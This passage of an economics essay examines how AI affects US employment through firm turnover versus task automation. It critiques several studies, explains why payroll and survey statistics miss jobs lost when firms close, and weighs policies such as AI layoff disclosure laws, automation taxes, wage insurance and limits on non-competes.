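Esposito and Zhang's model offers one explanation for the lack of a visible effect. In the simulations, AI initially does a fifth of all tasks and then becomes 50 percent more efficient, so employers give it more tasks. Starting a new project also takes less of a founder's time. Companies can save labour on existing products at once, but they need time to sell more of them. In the main version, sales of an existing product take about three and a half years to get halfway to their new level.

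If the whole improvement arrives in one day, companies save 4.75 percent of the hours they pay for. They add back 0.17 percent by hiring people to develop new products, which leaves the 4.6 percent fall mentioned earlier. If the same improvement arrives gradually, sales can grow in response to the first savings before later ones arrive.

| Time over which the improvement arrives | Largest fall in paid hours | Hours recover after |
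|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.6% | 3 years |
| 2 years | 1.1% | 4 years |
| 5 years | 0.4% | 6 years |
| 7 years | 0.23% | 7 years |
| 10 years | 0.07% | 7 years |

American employment has not dropped by anything like 4.6 percent, so the sudden version is wrong for an improvement of this size. Esposito and Zhang think seven years is closest to how AI has spread. But a fall of 0.23 percent would not be visible in national employment figures, which also reflect the recovery from the pandemic and changes in interest rates. The lack of a visible effect is therefore consistent with either a slow effect or none.

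Larger changes that offset each other can also produce a small total. Fifteen years into the seven-year version, paid hours on the original products are lower than without AI by 1.8 percent of all the hours worked at the start. Hours spent on newer products and on developing more of them are higher by 2.1 percent on the same base, for a net gain of 0.3 percent. If getting richer leads people to cut their hours more than the main version assumes, total hours are still about half a percent lower after fifteen years.

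The model is a better guide to the timing of automation than to firm turnover. Its newer products can come from old or new companies, and 5 percent of products disappear each year however good AI becomes, so a new insurer that uses AI cannot drive an old one out of business any faster than usual. The model also has no unemployment, because wages adjust until everyone works the hours they want. In the sudden version, real wages initially fall by 9 percent.

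Both authors are affiliated with a company called micro1. The paper does not explain what the company does, which makes it hard for readers to judge whether micro1 has an interest in the conclusions. The workplace data are public, so other researchers can check that part.

The seven-year path may also be too slow. The share of American employers using AI rose from 17 percent in November 2025 to 24 percent in October 2026, but the workplace data end in March 2026, so they don't cover employers that adopted AI later.

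### The best case for turnover

Makridis and Johnston argue that studies of particular occupations and large employers miss jobs that appear elsewhere. Software developers, for example, may lose jobs at big companies while new firms hire people for work that uses AI. To measure the net effect, they used government employment records from 2017 to 2024 that cover more than 95 percent of American employers, including firms that opened or closed during that period.

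The study compared the same industry in different states. For example, the oil industry in Texas employs a different mix of programmers and other staff than the oil industry in Oklahoma, so AI should affect the two differently. By 2024, one standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with about 10 percent more output, 3.9 percent more employment and 4.8 percent higher total wages. All the job growth came from work where AI assists people. Where AI could do the work on its own, exposure had no clear effect on employment, and total wages fell slightly.

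Workers received less than their usual share of the gain. If an industry produces $100 and pays $60 of it in wages, a 10 percent rise in output adds $10 and a 4.8 percent rise in the wage bill adds $2.88. Workers get about 29 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 60 cents of each dollar before, and the labour share falls from 60 percent to about 57 percent. Makridis and Johnston put the fall at five percentage points, but their figures imply about three.

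The job gains contradict the results of Esposito and Zhang, who found no sign of higher total employment in more exposed industries. The comparison between states may explain the difference, because it can mislead in the same way as comparing robot users with their competitors. If AI helps Texan oil companies win contracts from Oklahoman ones, Texas, the more exposed state, gains jobs relative to Oklahoma even if the industry as a whole gains none.

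### Gains that started before ChatGPT

The employment gains began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Makridis and Johnston attribute the early start to earlier tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and Jasper, which drafts marketing copy. They also note that venture capital investment in AI startups rose 139 percent in 2021.

Some programmers and marketing departments used these tools, but probably too few to raise employment across whole industries. So few employers were using AI in September 2023 that its effect two years earlier was probably very small. Investment in startups reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure how much other firms were already using AI.

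The pandemic is a more likely explanation for at least the early part of the gain. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected a whole state or a whole industry equally, but not of a shock that affected the same industry differently across states. If office staff make up a larger share of the oil industry's workforce in Texas than in Oklahoma, a larger share of its Texan workers could work from home in 2020 and 2021. The industry's output and employment might then have grown faster in Texas even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a temporary boom of this kind in exposed occupations.

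A gain that started in 2021 and grew faster as AI use spread would be more convincing than one that appeared mostly before 2023. Either way, the estimates stop in 2024, when far fewer firms used AI than now.

### Worker turnover is not firm turnover

Makridis and Johnston find that the job gains were concentrated in states with high labour market turnover before AI, which is their main evidence for reallocation. In states with low turnover, the effect on employment was close to zero. They conclude that AI creates jobs when workers can move easily between occupations and firms, and describe new firms as an important source of the new roles.

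But labour market turnover measures how often workers join and leave employers, and it can be high even if no firm opens or closes. Suppose two old insurers each employ 500 people, and every year 100 people leave each one to join the other. A fifth of the workers change employers every year, but both firms stay open and keep the same number of staff. Firm turnover and the between-firm shift in the earlier formula for splitting a change in jobs are therefore both zero.

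Firm turnover causes some worker turnover, because people change jobs when employers close and new ones hire. States where workers change jobs often may therefore have more new firms. They may also have younger workers, more restaurants or faster population growth, any of which could help an industry expand for reasons unrelated to AI.

The government records could include many jobs at new AI firms, but the published results do not separate them from jobs at old ones. A better test would group states by how many firms opened and closed before AI, and count later job gains at new and old firms separately. If the gains were largest in states with high firm turnover, and mostly at new firms, the turnover explanation would be much stronger. It would still need to account for why exposed workers have been switching employers less since language models arrived.

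## What do the usual statistics miss?

Most data on AI and jobs follow firms that already exist and stay open. They can show automation inside those firms, but they miss much of what happens when firms open, close or take each other's customers. If most studies find that AI changes employment by automating tasks, that may be partly because automation is easier to observe.

### Firms that drop out of the data

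In the four-firm example, a balanced panel would include only the survivors, firms A and B, whose combined employment falls 7.5 percent, from 800 to 740, while the industry as a whole loses 14 percent of its jobs. Statisticians call this kind of error survivor bias.

The panel can also overstate job losses. If firm D employs 240 people, the industry loses only 2 percent of its jobs, but the panel still shows a loss of 7.5 percent. A researcher with only the panel data cannot tell whether it overstates or understates the loss.

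The payroll study of young workers relies mainly on a balanced panel, which contains no firm founded after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment grew faster in this panel than in ADP's unbalanced data or in national statistics, and they suggest that surviving firms may also grow faster. The total growth they report is therefore probably too high. Missing firms are less of a problem for the gap between exposed and other occupations, because they distort it only if their mix of jobs was different or changed differently.

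### What firm-by-time effects remove

Many studies compare workers only with colleagues at the same firm in the same year. Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Labor, Despite AI*, did this after linking a Census Bureau survey on AI use to the W-2 forms on which American employers report each worker's pay. In simplified form, their equation for worker i at firm j in year t is

wage growth = αᵢ + αⱼₜ + β × Tᵢ + other factors + error

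T is 1 if the worker's occupation is in the top tenth for AI exposure and 0 otherwise. αᵢ accounts for each worker's usual wage growth. αⱼₜ, a firm-by-time effect, is the same for everyone at the firm that year. Leaving the other terms aside, an exposed worker's wage grows by αⱼₜ + β and a less exposed colleague's by αⱼₜ. The difference is β, so anything that affects everyone at the firm equally cancels out.

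The same happens if the equation measures jobs instead of wages. Suppose firm B, which loses a third of its customers, cuts clerks by 43 percent and other staff by 33 percent. Then β is −10 percentage points, which leaves out the 33 percent cut common to both groups.

Adding firm C to the data would not help, because employment falls by 100 percent in every group of its staff and the firm-by-time effect absorbs the whole loss. Firm D has no earlier staff to compare with. Firm-by-time effects therefore remove the between-firm shift and firm turnover, even from a dataset that includes every firm.

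Researchers use these effects because a firm that adopts AI may be growing anyway, and comparing colleagues keeps that growth from being mistaken for an effect of AI. The method can show whether AI changes the mix of work inside a firm, but β does not measure AI's total effect on employment.

Chequer and colleagues found that around the time a firm adopted AI, pay grew by 2 to 3 percent more for exposed workers than for their coworkers. Exposed workers were also no more likely to have the very low earnings that suggest a layoff. But this test would also show no difference if a firm laid off exposed and other workers at the same rate. The average hides some losses too, since exposed workers did roughly 6 to 7 percent worse at firms that were cutting staff.

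### What employers can report

Chequer and colleagues report results from the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, in which firms were asked directly about AI's effect on their workforce. Of the firms that used AI, 83 percent said it had not changed the number of people they employed, 10 percent reported an increase and 6 percent a decrease. In the more recent survey that Bonney and colleagues analysed, only 2 percent of firms reported a decrease.

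Surveys like these reach only firms that are still operating, and the questions concern each firm's own use of AI. In the four-firm example, firm A could truthfully report that AI had increased its workforce, which rose from 500 to 540. Firm B doesn't use AI, firm C no longer exists, and firm D has never replaced anyone. No firm would report losing a job to AI, even though the industry lost 140 jobs.

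Tallies of AI layoffs have a similar gap because they include only cuts that employers attribute to AI. Chegg's cuts would count, since the company named AI as a cause. A translation agency that quietly closed after its clients turned to chatbots probably wouldn't count, and neither would an insurer that stopped replacing clerks who retired. A tally can also be too high, because a company that cuts jobs after its sales fall may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Laws requiring employers to report AI layoffs would have the same problems.

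### How monthly figures allow for new firms

The monthly US payroll figures come from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which together employ about a quarter of payroll workers. *Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker, 2026) explains that a new workplace cannot enter the sample until at least a year after its first hire. A workplace that closes usually just stops answering, and so do many that are still open.

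The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Net Birth-Death Model* describes a two-part solution. First, the Bureau leaves closed workplaces out of its growth calculation, which in effect assumes that their jobs grew at the same rate as jobs at the workplaces that stayed open. Suppose the sampled workplaces have 1,000 workers, and workplaces employing 50 of them close. Employment at the rest grows from 950 to 969, or 2 percent. The Bureau applies that 2 percent to all 1,000 and estimates 1,020 jobs. The 51 jobs above the 969 counted stand in for jobs at new workplaces that the survey cannot yet reach.

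This works because openings and closings usually rise and fall together, but it tends to leave out some of the jobs at new workplaces. If those workplaces really have 70 workers, the estimate is 19 too low. The Bureau therefore applies the same procedure to about five years of complete tax records, measures the error in each month and uses a statistical model to forecast the error. It then includes the forecast in the monthly estimate.

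The forecasts are large compared with recent job growth. From November 2025 to October 2026 they add up to 940,000 jobs, while employment outside farming rose by 922,000. Neither figure is seasonally adjusted, and employment for the last two months is preliminary. The forecasts cover only the part of openings and closings that the first step misses, so their total does not measure how many of the net new jobs came from new firms.

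Decker gives a more direct figure from tax records. In the year to March 2025, jobs added by workplace openings minus jobs lost to closings made up roughly half of the growth in private employment, the highest share since the data began in 1994. This fits a larger role for firm turnover, but the share also rises when existing workplaces add fewer jobs, and openings include new branches of old firms.

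The forecasts can go wrong if AI changes how firms open and close. The tax records behind them arrive six to nine months late, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* warns that sharp changes in trend can cause large errors. Starting with the January 2026 figures, the Bureau has therefore also used each month's job growth at surveyed workplaces. It had used this method temporarily before, which made the 2025 revision about 200,000 jobs smaller, according to Decker.

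The new method could still mislead because it relies on the past relationship between growth at existing workplaces and the net effect of openings and closings. If AI-native firms grew by taking business from older ones, that relationship would weaken or reverse, and the model might forecast fewer jobs at new firms when there were actually more.

### Revisions and what causes them

Once a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics replaces its March estimate of employment with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance tax records. The Bureau lowered its March 2024 estimate by 598,000 jobs before seasonal adjustment. It lowered the March 2025 estimate by 862,000, or 0.5 percent of employment, according to its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). A typical revision over the previous ten years was 0.2 percent.

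Decker attributes only 14 percent of the 2025 private-sector revision to errors in the forecast for openings and closings, so the revision is weak evidence that the monthly figures missed a wave of closures. The rest came mainly from the survey of existing workplaces, either because those that didn't respond were growing more slowly than those that did or because survey answers differed from tax records. The 14 percent share would have been higher if the Bureau had not already updated some of its forecasts.

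The next revision looks much smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts it at −79,000 jobs for March 2026, and the final figure is due in February 2027. The estimate for the information sector rises by 87,000 jobs, or 3 percent. The monthly figures had therefore overstated job losses in one of the sectors most exposed to AI.

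Even an accurate revision gives little information about when jobs appeared or disappeared, because the Bureau spreads the correction evenly over the preceding months. A burst of closures in October would look like a gradual loss of jobs over the whole year.

### Waiting for closures to appear

*Business Employment Dynamics* counts openings and closings from tax records instead of estimating them, but the figures come out about seven months after each quarter ends. Figures on permanent closures take another three quarters, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics waits to see whether a closed workplace reopens. The October 2026 edition covers openings up to March 2026 but permanent closures only up to June 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, 310,000 workplaces with a total of 923,000 jobs closed permanently.

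If a translation agency closes in November 2026, its lost jobs should appear in the figures for closing workplaces around July 2027. The closure should count as permanent around April 2028.

The yearly Business Dynamics Statistics are better for studying turnover because they separate new firms from new branches of old ones, but they are slower to come out. The 2023 data came out in September 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025), and Esposito and Zhang were still using that edition in November 2026. It covers at most 13 months after ChatGPT's release, so most research on AI and turnover since then has had to use workplace data, business applications or private databases instead.

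### Work without a payroll

Founders who work alone and most freelancers don't appear in these payroll counts. According to Esposito and Zhang, the number of nonemployer businesses in the United States rose by 1.56 million in 2024, or 5.1 percent, while private payrolls grew by only 0.89 million jobs. The increase in nonemployer businesses is not equivalent to 1.56 million new jobs.

A nonemployer business may be very small. The Census Bureau (2025) includes any that is subject to federal income tax and has yearly receipts of at least $1,000, or $1 in construction. According to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each business tax return counts separately, so someone who files returns for two businesses can count twice. The business also may not be its owner's main source of income. A teacher who earns $3,000 by selling lesson plans online would add one to the count of nonemployers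 and also appear on a school's payroll.

Esposito and Zhang try to make the counts comparable. The average nonemployer business took in $57,600 in 2023 and the average payroll job paid $68,300, so they calculate that the new businesses were worth about 1.3 million jobs:

1.56 million × 57,600 ÷ 68,300 = 1.3 million

This is probably too high. Receipts are what a business takes in before expenses, while a wage is what the worker receives. New businesses may also earn less than established ones. If the additional businesses earned their owners less than about $39,000 on average after expenses, they were equivalent to fewer than 0.89 million payroll jobs. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that most nonemployer businesses are part-time but still conclude that work outside payrolls grew by more, which the figures do not establish.

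They do not show that AI caused the growth, either. The number of nonemployers grew faster than the number of employer businesses almost every year from 2012 to 2023 (Shoemaker, 2025, *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year*). The number of nonemployers rose 5.1 percent in 2024, well above the earlier average of 2.7 percent a year, and AI may have contributed to the acceleration. Some of the growth may also be existing work done under a new arrangement. If a publisher dismisses a copywriter and then buys the same work from her as a freelancer, there is one fewer payroll job and one more business.

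AI companies also create work outside payrolls by paying experts, nearly always as contractors, to write examples and check answers for training models. Esposito and Zhang cite a report that one supplier of such work pays about 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each. They estimate that the largest suppliers together provide the equivalent of tens of thousands of full-time jobs, which is small compared with payroll employment.

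### Mergers that look like closures

A firm can disappear from the data without anyone losing a job. Suppose firm A buys firm C and keeps all 200 of its workers in the same office. Firm-level data would show 200 jobs lost when C exits and 200 gained at A. The industry total would be right, but the formula would count the change of owner as firm turnover and a shift of jobs between firms. Counting workplaces would avoid this error, since C's office never closed.

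Takeovers can also make young firms look less important. If a 40-year-old software company buys a three-year-old AI startup, the startup's jobs move into the figures for old firms. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that mergers and changes of industry can shift workplaces between groups, so their 42 percent for the computing era does not track a fixed set of firms under the same owners. This could seriously distort the figures for AI if large companies buy many of the most successful startups.

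Reorganisations cause similar errors. An insurer might move its claims department into a new subsidiary with its own tax number. Unless statisticians link the old and new records, they will count this as one office closing and another opening, even though the same people work there.

### Comparing lost hours with new ones

Esposito and Zhang propose a statistic that would compare work lost to automation with work that new activities add. Their net reinstatement ratio covers everything since a chosen starting year:

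net reinstatement ratio = paid hours in additional activities ÷ paid hours of tasks lost to automation

If automation removes 100 hours of paid work and new activities provide 80, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio above 1 means new activities provide more paid work than automation removes. The ratio excludes unpaid hours that founders put into their own projects.

The hours lost to AI are hard to measure because nobody can observe how much work people would have done without it. A historical version of the ratio varies widely depending on how losses are counted. Esposito and Zhang estimate that about 32.4 million full-time US workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1990. Occupations that shrank over the same period lost 11.1 million workers, which gives a ratio of 2.92. If the losses also include occupations that grew more slowly than total employment, they come to 29.6 million and the ratio falls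 to 1.09. Neither ratio isolates the effect of automation, because imports or changing tastes can also shrink an occupation.

The ratio also does not distinguish old firms from new ones. Calculating the numerator separately for each group would show which provided the new work.

Late recording would make the ratio too low. If new activities provide 90 hours for every 100 lost, but statistics have picked up only 60 of them so far, the ratio appears to be 0.6 instead of 0.9. Esposito and Zhang estimate the effect using their simulation in which AI improves over seven years. They add a delay before work on newer products enters the statistics, but still count work on existing products immediately.

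| Average delay in recording new work | Apparent largest fall in paid hours | Hours appear to recover after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 6.9 years |
| 1 year | 0.60% | 7.7 years |
| 2 years | 0.84% | 9.3 years |
| 3 years | 0.99% | 11.7 years |

In the simulation, counting work on newer products one to three years late therefore makes the largest loss look about three to four times its true size. The upper end seems too high for payroll data, because the simulation delays all hours spent on newer products, including those at established companies whose new employees go straight onto the payroll. A long delay is more realistic for work that starts with contractors and later becomes a regular job. The simulation also assumes that statisticians learn about lost work at once, although permanent closures take longer to confirm than openings.

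### A better count

The most useful new statistic would be an annual breakdown of each industry's job changes, using the earlier formula, with separate figures for firms that use AI and firms that don't. Researchers could then see, for example, whether non-users close more often in industries where their competitors use AI.

To avoid survivor bias, statisticians would have to record each firm's AI use in a starting year and then follow every firm in tax records, including those that close or stop answering surveys. They would also have to add new firms each year and ask them about their AI use.

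Tracing workers would help separate real closures from closures that exist only on paper. If 180 of firm C's 200 employees appeared together at firm A the next year, A had probably taken C over. If they had scattered to 50 employers, or had no earnings, C had probably closed. Tracing workers would also show how many from closing firms found jobs at entrants and how much pay they lost.

American agencies already hold most of the information:

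| What the count needs | Existing records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms use AI | Two Census Bureau surveys, covering about 460,000 firms in 2023 and 1.2 million in 2025 | The larger survey is voluntary |
| When firms open and close | Census Bureau records back to 1976 | Mergers can look like exits |
| When a founder first hires | Applications for tax numbers, linked to first payroll taxes | A firm may be active long before it hires |
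| How much firms produce | Revenue from surveys and tax returns | Revenue also changes with prices |
| Where workers go | W-2 forms | The forms do not give occupations |
| Work by people without employees | Business tax returns | The returns do not give hours |

The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2024* (2024) already links business applications to first payroll taxes. Chequer and colleagues say their work is the first to link firms' adoption of AI to workers' wage histories. They have also linked a 2024 survey that covers chatbots to that year's W-2 forms, but the Census Bureau has not yet released the results. So far they have compared workers at the same firm. The same data could help measure shifts between firms if researchers left out the firm-by-time effects and found another way to account for firms that were already growing before they adopted AI.

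The lack of data on workers' occupations is a bigger obstacle to measuring task substitution. Chequer and colleagues had to get occupations from a separate household survey, which supplied them for only about 16 percent of the W-2 forms. That is enough to study the country as a whole, but probably not enough to compare clerks at small insurers that closed with clerks at those that survived.

Linking all these records would still leave out AI use by customers, such as the students who left Chegg for chatbots. Statisticians could account for business customers by combining data on which industries buy from each other with data on the buyers' use of AI. To account for consumers, they would need to ask households what they have stopped paying for since they began using AI.

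## What would it change in policy?

A claims clerk needs much the same help whether her insurer gave her work to AI or closed after losing its customers to a leaner competitor. Legislators have mostly written their proposals on AI and jobs for employers that automate work. Some would not cover jobs lost when a firm closes because of competition, and a few could make such closures more common.

### Reporting AI layoffs

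The main federal proposal in the United States, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would require listed companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they laid off because AI took over their work, how many they hired because of AI, how many vacancies they left unfilled because AI does the work, and how many people they are retraining because of AI. The Labor Department would decide which private companies must also report. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in November 2025, and House members introduced a version in June 2026. Neither has become law.

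The count of unfilled vacancies may be the most useful of the four, since young people seem to have lost out mainly through slower hiring. An insurer that stops replacing clerks would have to report the unfilled jobs. The count of layoffs has a larger gap, because it includes a layoff only if it is "substantially due to" AI doing what the dismissed person did. On a generous reading, a translation agency that loses its clients to chatbots would report laying off its translators but not its receptionist, whose work the chatbots did not take over. If the agency closes, its layoffs may go unreported because nobody is left to report them.

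Several states instead add a question about AI to the notices that employers must already send before large layoffs. California's governor signed such a law on September 30, 2026. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), covers workplaces with at least 75 employees. They must give 60 days' notice before they close, relocate or lay off 50 or more people within 30 days. If AI "replacing or automating employment positions" is a substantial cause, the notice must also list the jobs, the work AI will do and the type of AI.

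A closing insurer would have to send the notice, so the state would at least learn of the closure. But if the insurer closed because a competitor used AI to undercut it, it could reasonably leave out the section on AI, since AI hadn't replaced any of its own staff. The law also doesn't cover slower hiring. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), earlier versions required a notice when an employer stopped hiring for a job because of AI. Legislators replaced that requirement with a single state report, due by January 2028.

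Connecticut's version took effect in October, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). New York added its question in 2025, and in the following year no employer cited AI. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all the cuts it recorded. The cuts attributed to AI are still only about 0.5 percent of the roughly 30 million jobs that American workplaces shed in a year.

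New York's legislature has since passed a broader bill. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees, and all listed companies, to estimate each year how many workers AI displaced and how many they hired because of it, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

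GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Job losses from firm failures are even harder to attribute, because the owner may not know why customers left. States could get rough answers by asking every closing employer whether it had lost business to AI products or to competitors that use AI.

### Taxing automation

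The argument for taxing automation is that a firm does not bear the full cost of replacing a worker. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), workers who lose their jobs have less to spend, and each firm considers only its own share of the lost sales. Suppose ten firms sell to one another's workers. Replacing one worker saves a firm $30,000 but costs the ten firms $40,000 in profit between them. The firm that automates bears $4,000 of that loss, so it gains $26,000. If all ten do the same, each saves $30,000 and loses $40,000. Falling wages reduce the saving from automation, but each firm still ignores the same fraction of the loss it causes.

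This argument depends on total spending falling. If the owners spend the $30,000, or customers spend what they save through lower prices, much of the lost demand returns. The model also gives no reason to exempt new firms, since an entrant that never hires a worker reduces wage spending as much as an incumbent that replaces one.

Many possible taxes would exempt new firms anyway. In the four-firm example, firm A is an incumbent that uses AI for an eighth of its tasks and makes 600 units. Firm D is an entrant that uses AI for half of its tasks and makes 200. The old method needs one worker per unit. At firm A, AI does the work of 75 people, but checking the results takes 15 workers, so A needs 60 fewer people than it would with the old method for the same output.

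| A $1,000 tax on each | Firm A pays | Firm D pays |
|---|---|---|
| Worker laid off because of AI | $0 | $0 |
| Worker a firm no longer needs for its current output | $60,000 | $0 |
| Worker's worth of tasks that AI does | $75,000 | $100,000 |

The tax on layoffs raises no revenue, because A's workforce grew and D never dismissed anyone. The tax on saved workers falls only on the incumbent that adapts. It raises the cost of updating an old firm but not of starting a new one, so more of the change would happen through closures, which are usually harder on workers.

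The tax on AI's work costs D $500 per unit and A $125. It would slow both routes, but it would also discourage AI that helps workers without replacing them. It could also reduce employment in industries that compete with foreign firms. Aghion and colleagues' results from France suggest that automation raises employment most in those industries, and foreign competitors would not pay the tax.

A tax on profits would share the gains from AI without trying to steer how firms use it. Makridis and Johnston, who found that workers get less than their usual share of those gains, mention employee ownership as one way to give workers more. They do not know whether the profits will last, since competition may eventually force firms to pass them on to customers. A profits tax would still apply if profits moved from old firms to new ones or to AI suppliers, though startups often make no profit for years.

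### The case for slowing down

Some economists would slow AI's adoption even if the final number of lost jobs stayed the same. In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), displaced workers look for jobs in another part of the economy, where automation has not directly raised the demand for labour. The faster they arrive, the more wages fall there, and some workers may give up looking. Spreading the same job losses over more years gives employers there more time to hire them.

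That conclusion depends on what happens in the receiving industries. If cheaper insurance leaves households with more to spend in restaurants, restaurants will need more staff, and slowing AI will delay those jobs too. Makridis and Johnston oppose limiting adoption because limits would sacrifice productivity gains.

Rules that slowed automation only at existing employers would also do little to slow firm turnover. If existing insurers had to wait three years before automating claims, a new insurer that used AI from its first day would have three years to take their customers. A limit would have to cover new firms as well, and foreign suppliers for services that cross borders.

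### Insurance for lost pay

Unemployment insurance is one of the few existing policies that suit both routes, because it pays eligible workers whether their employer automated or closed. However, its funding affects the two differently. American states charge higher payroll taxes to employers whose former staff have claimed more benefits. An insurance company that lays off 400 clerks and survives will therefore pay more later, while one that shrinks by not replacing clerks who leave will not. If the company closes, other employers cover the cost. This system rewards gradual automation but has little influence on a firm that is about to fail.

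Unemployment benefits stop when a worker takes a new job, even one that pays much less. Lower pay in later jobs accounts for most of the long-term loss after a mass layoff, so The Hamilton Project's *Fundamental Restructuring of Unemployment Insurance* proposes wage insurance, which temporarily replaces part of the lost pay. If a clerk who earned $60,000 took a job that paid $44,000, a scheme that covered half of the gap for two years would pay her $8,000 a year.

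The United States has tried wage insurance for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers just old enough to qualify with workers slightly too young. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job soon afterwards and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The same researchers' summary, *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), finds that the programme also saved the government money on balance.

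NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* raises the concern that wage insurance could push people into poor jobs and leave them with low pay once the subsidy ends. The higher total earnings suggest that any such harm did not outweigh the benefit of returning to work sooner. An earlier study of Virginia, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues' *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021), finds that the trade programme's retraining may have worked about as well as wage insurance in the long run. Neither study covers people who lost work to AI, who would find it harder to return to work quickly if AI reduced demand for their occupation at every employer.

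The trade programme required proof that trade had caused the job losses. A similar rule for AI would repeat the problem with layoff reports, and a receptionist at a failed translation agency might get nothing. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, recommends trials of wage insurance and training for the professions most likely to lose jobs. That would work well if AI takes over tasks, because the losses would be concentrated in certain occupations, but less well if firms close, because a closure affects everyone who works there. If a scheme were open to anyone who has lost a long-held job, nobody would have to decide whether AI was the cause.

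The need for retraining depends more on how AI displaces workers. Someone whose employer lost to a competitor may only need to find the same work elsewhere, but someone whose occupation is disappearing has to learn a new one. The main federal programme seems to do little for people who have to change occupations. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) finds that many participants returned to their old field and that most successes came from higher wages. Those wage gains may partly reflect a normal recovery after an unusually bad year. Employer-led training, especially apprenticeships, was most closely linked to good results.

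### People with no job to lose

A graduate who cannot find a first job has no layoff to report, usually has too little work history to claim unemployment benefits, and has no previous wage to insure. Both routes could leave more people in this position, because existing firms can cut junior hiring as they automate and AI-native firms tend to employ fewer entry-level workers.

Governments could pay employers to take on first-time workers, but much of the money would go to hiring that would have happened anyway. Suppose a subsidy pays $5,000 per hire and an employer would have hired nine of its ten recruits without it. The government then spends $50,000 to create one job. Limiting the subsidy to employers that employ more junior staff than before would lower the cost per extra job. But it would favour new firms, which start with no staff, even if their junior jobs only replaced ones at older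 firms.

The form of the subsidy also affects which firms it helps. Some bills in Congress offer tax credits for training workers, according to GovAI. A credit against profits tax is worth nothing at first to a startup that makes a loss, unless the government pays it out in cash. A cut in payroll tax helps any firm that hires, so it better suits an economy where new firms provide many of the jobs.

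### Protecting existing jobs

Short-time work schemes, which are common in Europe, let a firm cut everyone's hours instead of laying people off, while the government replaces part of the lost pay. They could work well for gradual automation. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 clerks needs a fifth less of their time after adopting AI, and 15 percent of them leave each year. The insurer could avoid layoffs by moving all the clerks to a four-day week and hiring no new ones. After about 17 months, it would be down to 800 clerks and could return them to full-time work.

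If the insurer is losing customers to a competitor, the same scheme may only delay the layoffs. Its clerks might work four days a week in the first year, three in the second and then lose their jobs anyway. Meanwhile, the growing competitor has fewer experienced clerks to recruit.

In *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023), Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that short-time work in Italy during the Great Recession greatly reduced hours but raised the number of people who kept their jobs. However, less productive firms were more likely to use it. When a firm's troubles lasted, the scheme gave its workers less long-term protection and held back employment growth at more productive firms. Many firms in that recession could expect their customers to return, but customers who switch to a cheaper AI service may not.

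Laws that make dismissal more expensive raise a similar problem. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler studied American states whose courts gave workers more protection against unfair dismissal. Fewer people moved into and out of jobs, fewer firms entered, productivity fell at existing factories, and factories used more capital per worker. If firms responded to AI in the same way, job protection could slow turnover while encouraging them to automate instead of hiring. But employment grew strongly after the change, which the researchers could not easily explain, and they called their findings tentative.

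Avoiding a layoff can be worth more than a year's pay to a worker, so job protection may be worthwhile even if it lowers productivity somewhat. It is most valuable when the employer is likely to survive. It cannot save a job at a firm with no customers, and its cost may discourage the new firm that would have hired the same worker.

### Easier moves between employers

Makridis and Johnston found job gains only in states where workers changed jobs often, and they want to make it easier for workers to move between jobs and for new firms to enter the market. Making it easier to change jobs should help whether AI acts through firm turnover or task automation, since a clerk who has lost her job needs to find another employer either way. It matters more for firm turnover, because new firms need to recruit people who already work elsewhere.

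Non-compete clauses are an obvious barrier because they stop people from joining or starting a competitor. Oregon banned them for hourly workers in 2008. *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr, 2022) found that the ban raised hourly wages by 2 to 3 percent on average and increased movement between jobs. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationally, but a court struck down the ban in 2024 before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

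California already voids most non-competes. It has also banned some contracts that have a similar effect, such as those that make staff repay the cost of their training if they leave, according to Faegre Drinker's *New California Laws for 2026 and Beyond* (2025). Employers can fairly object that a firm may not pay for training if a competitor can hire the worker the next month, and workers will need more training if AI changes tasks inside existing firms.

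Benefits that come with a job can also keep people in it. Brigitte Madrian's *Employment-Based Health Insurance and Job Mobility* (1994) estimated that employer health insurance reduced voluntary job changes among Americans who had it by about 25 percent. The effect may be smaller now that people can more easily buy insurance on their own. Portable benefits would also help freelancers and solo founders, who can't get most of the support available to employees.

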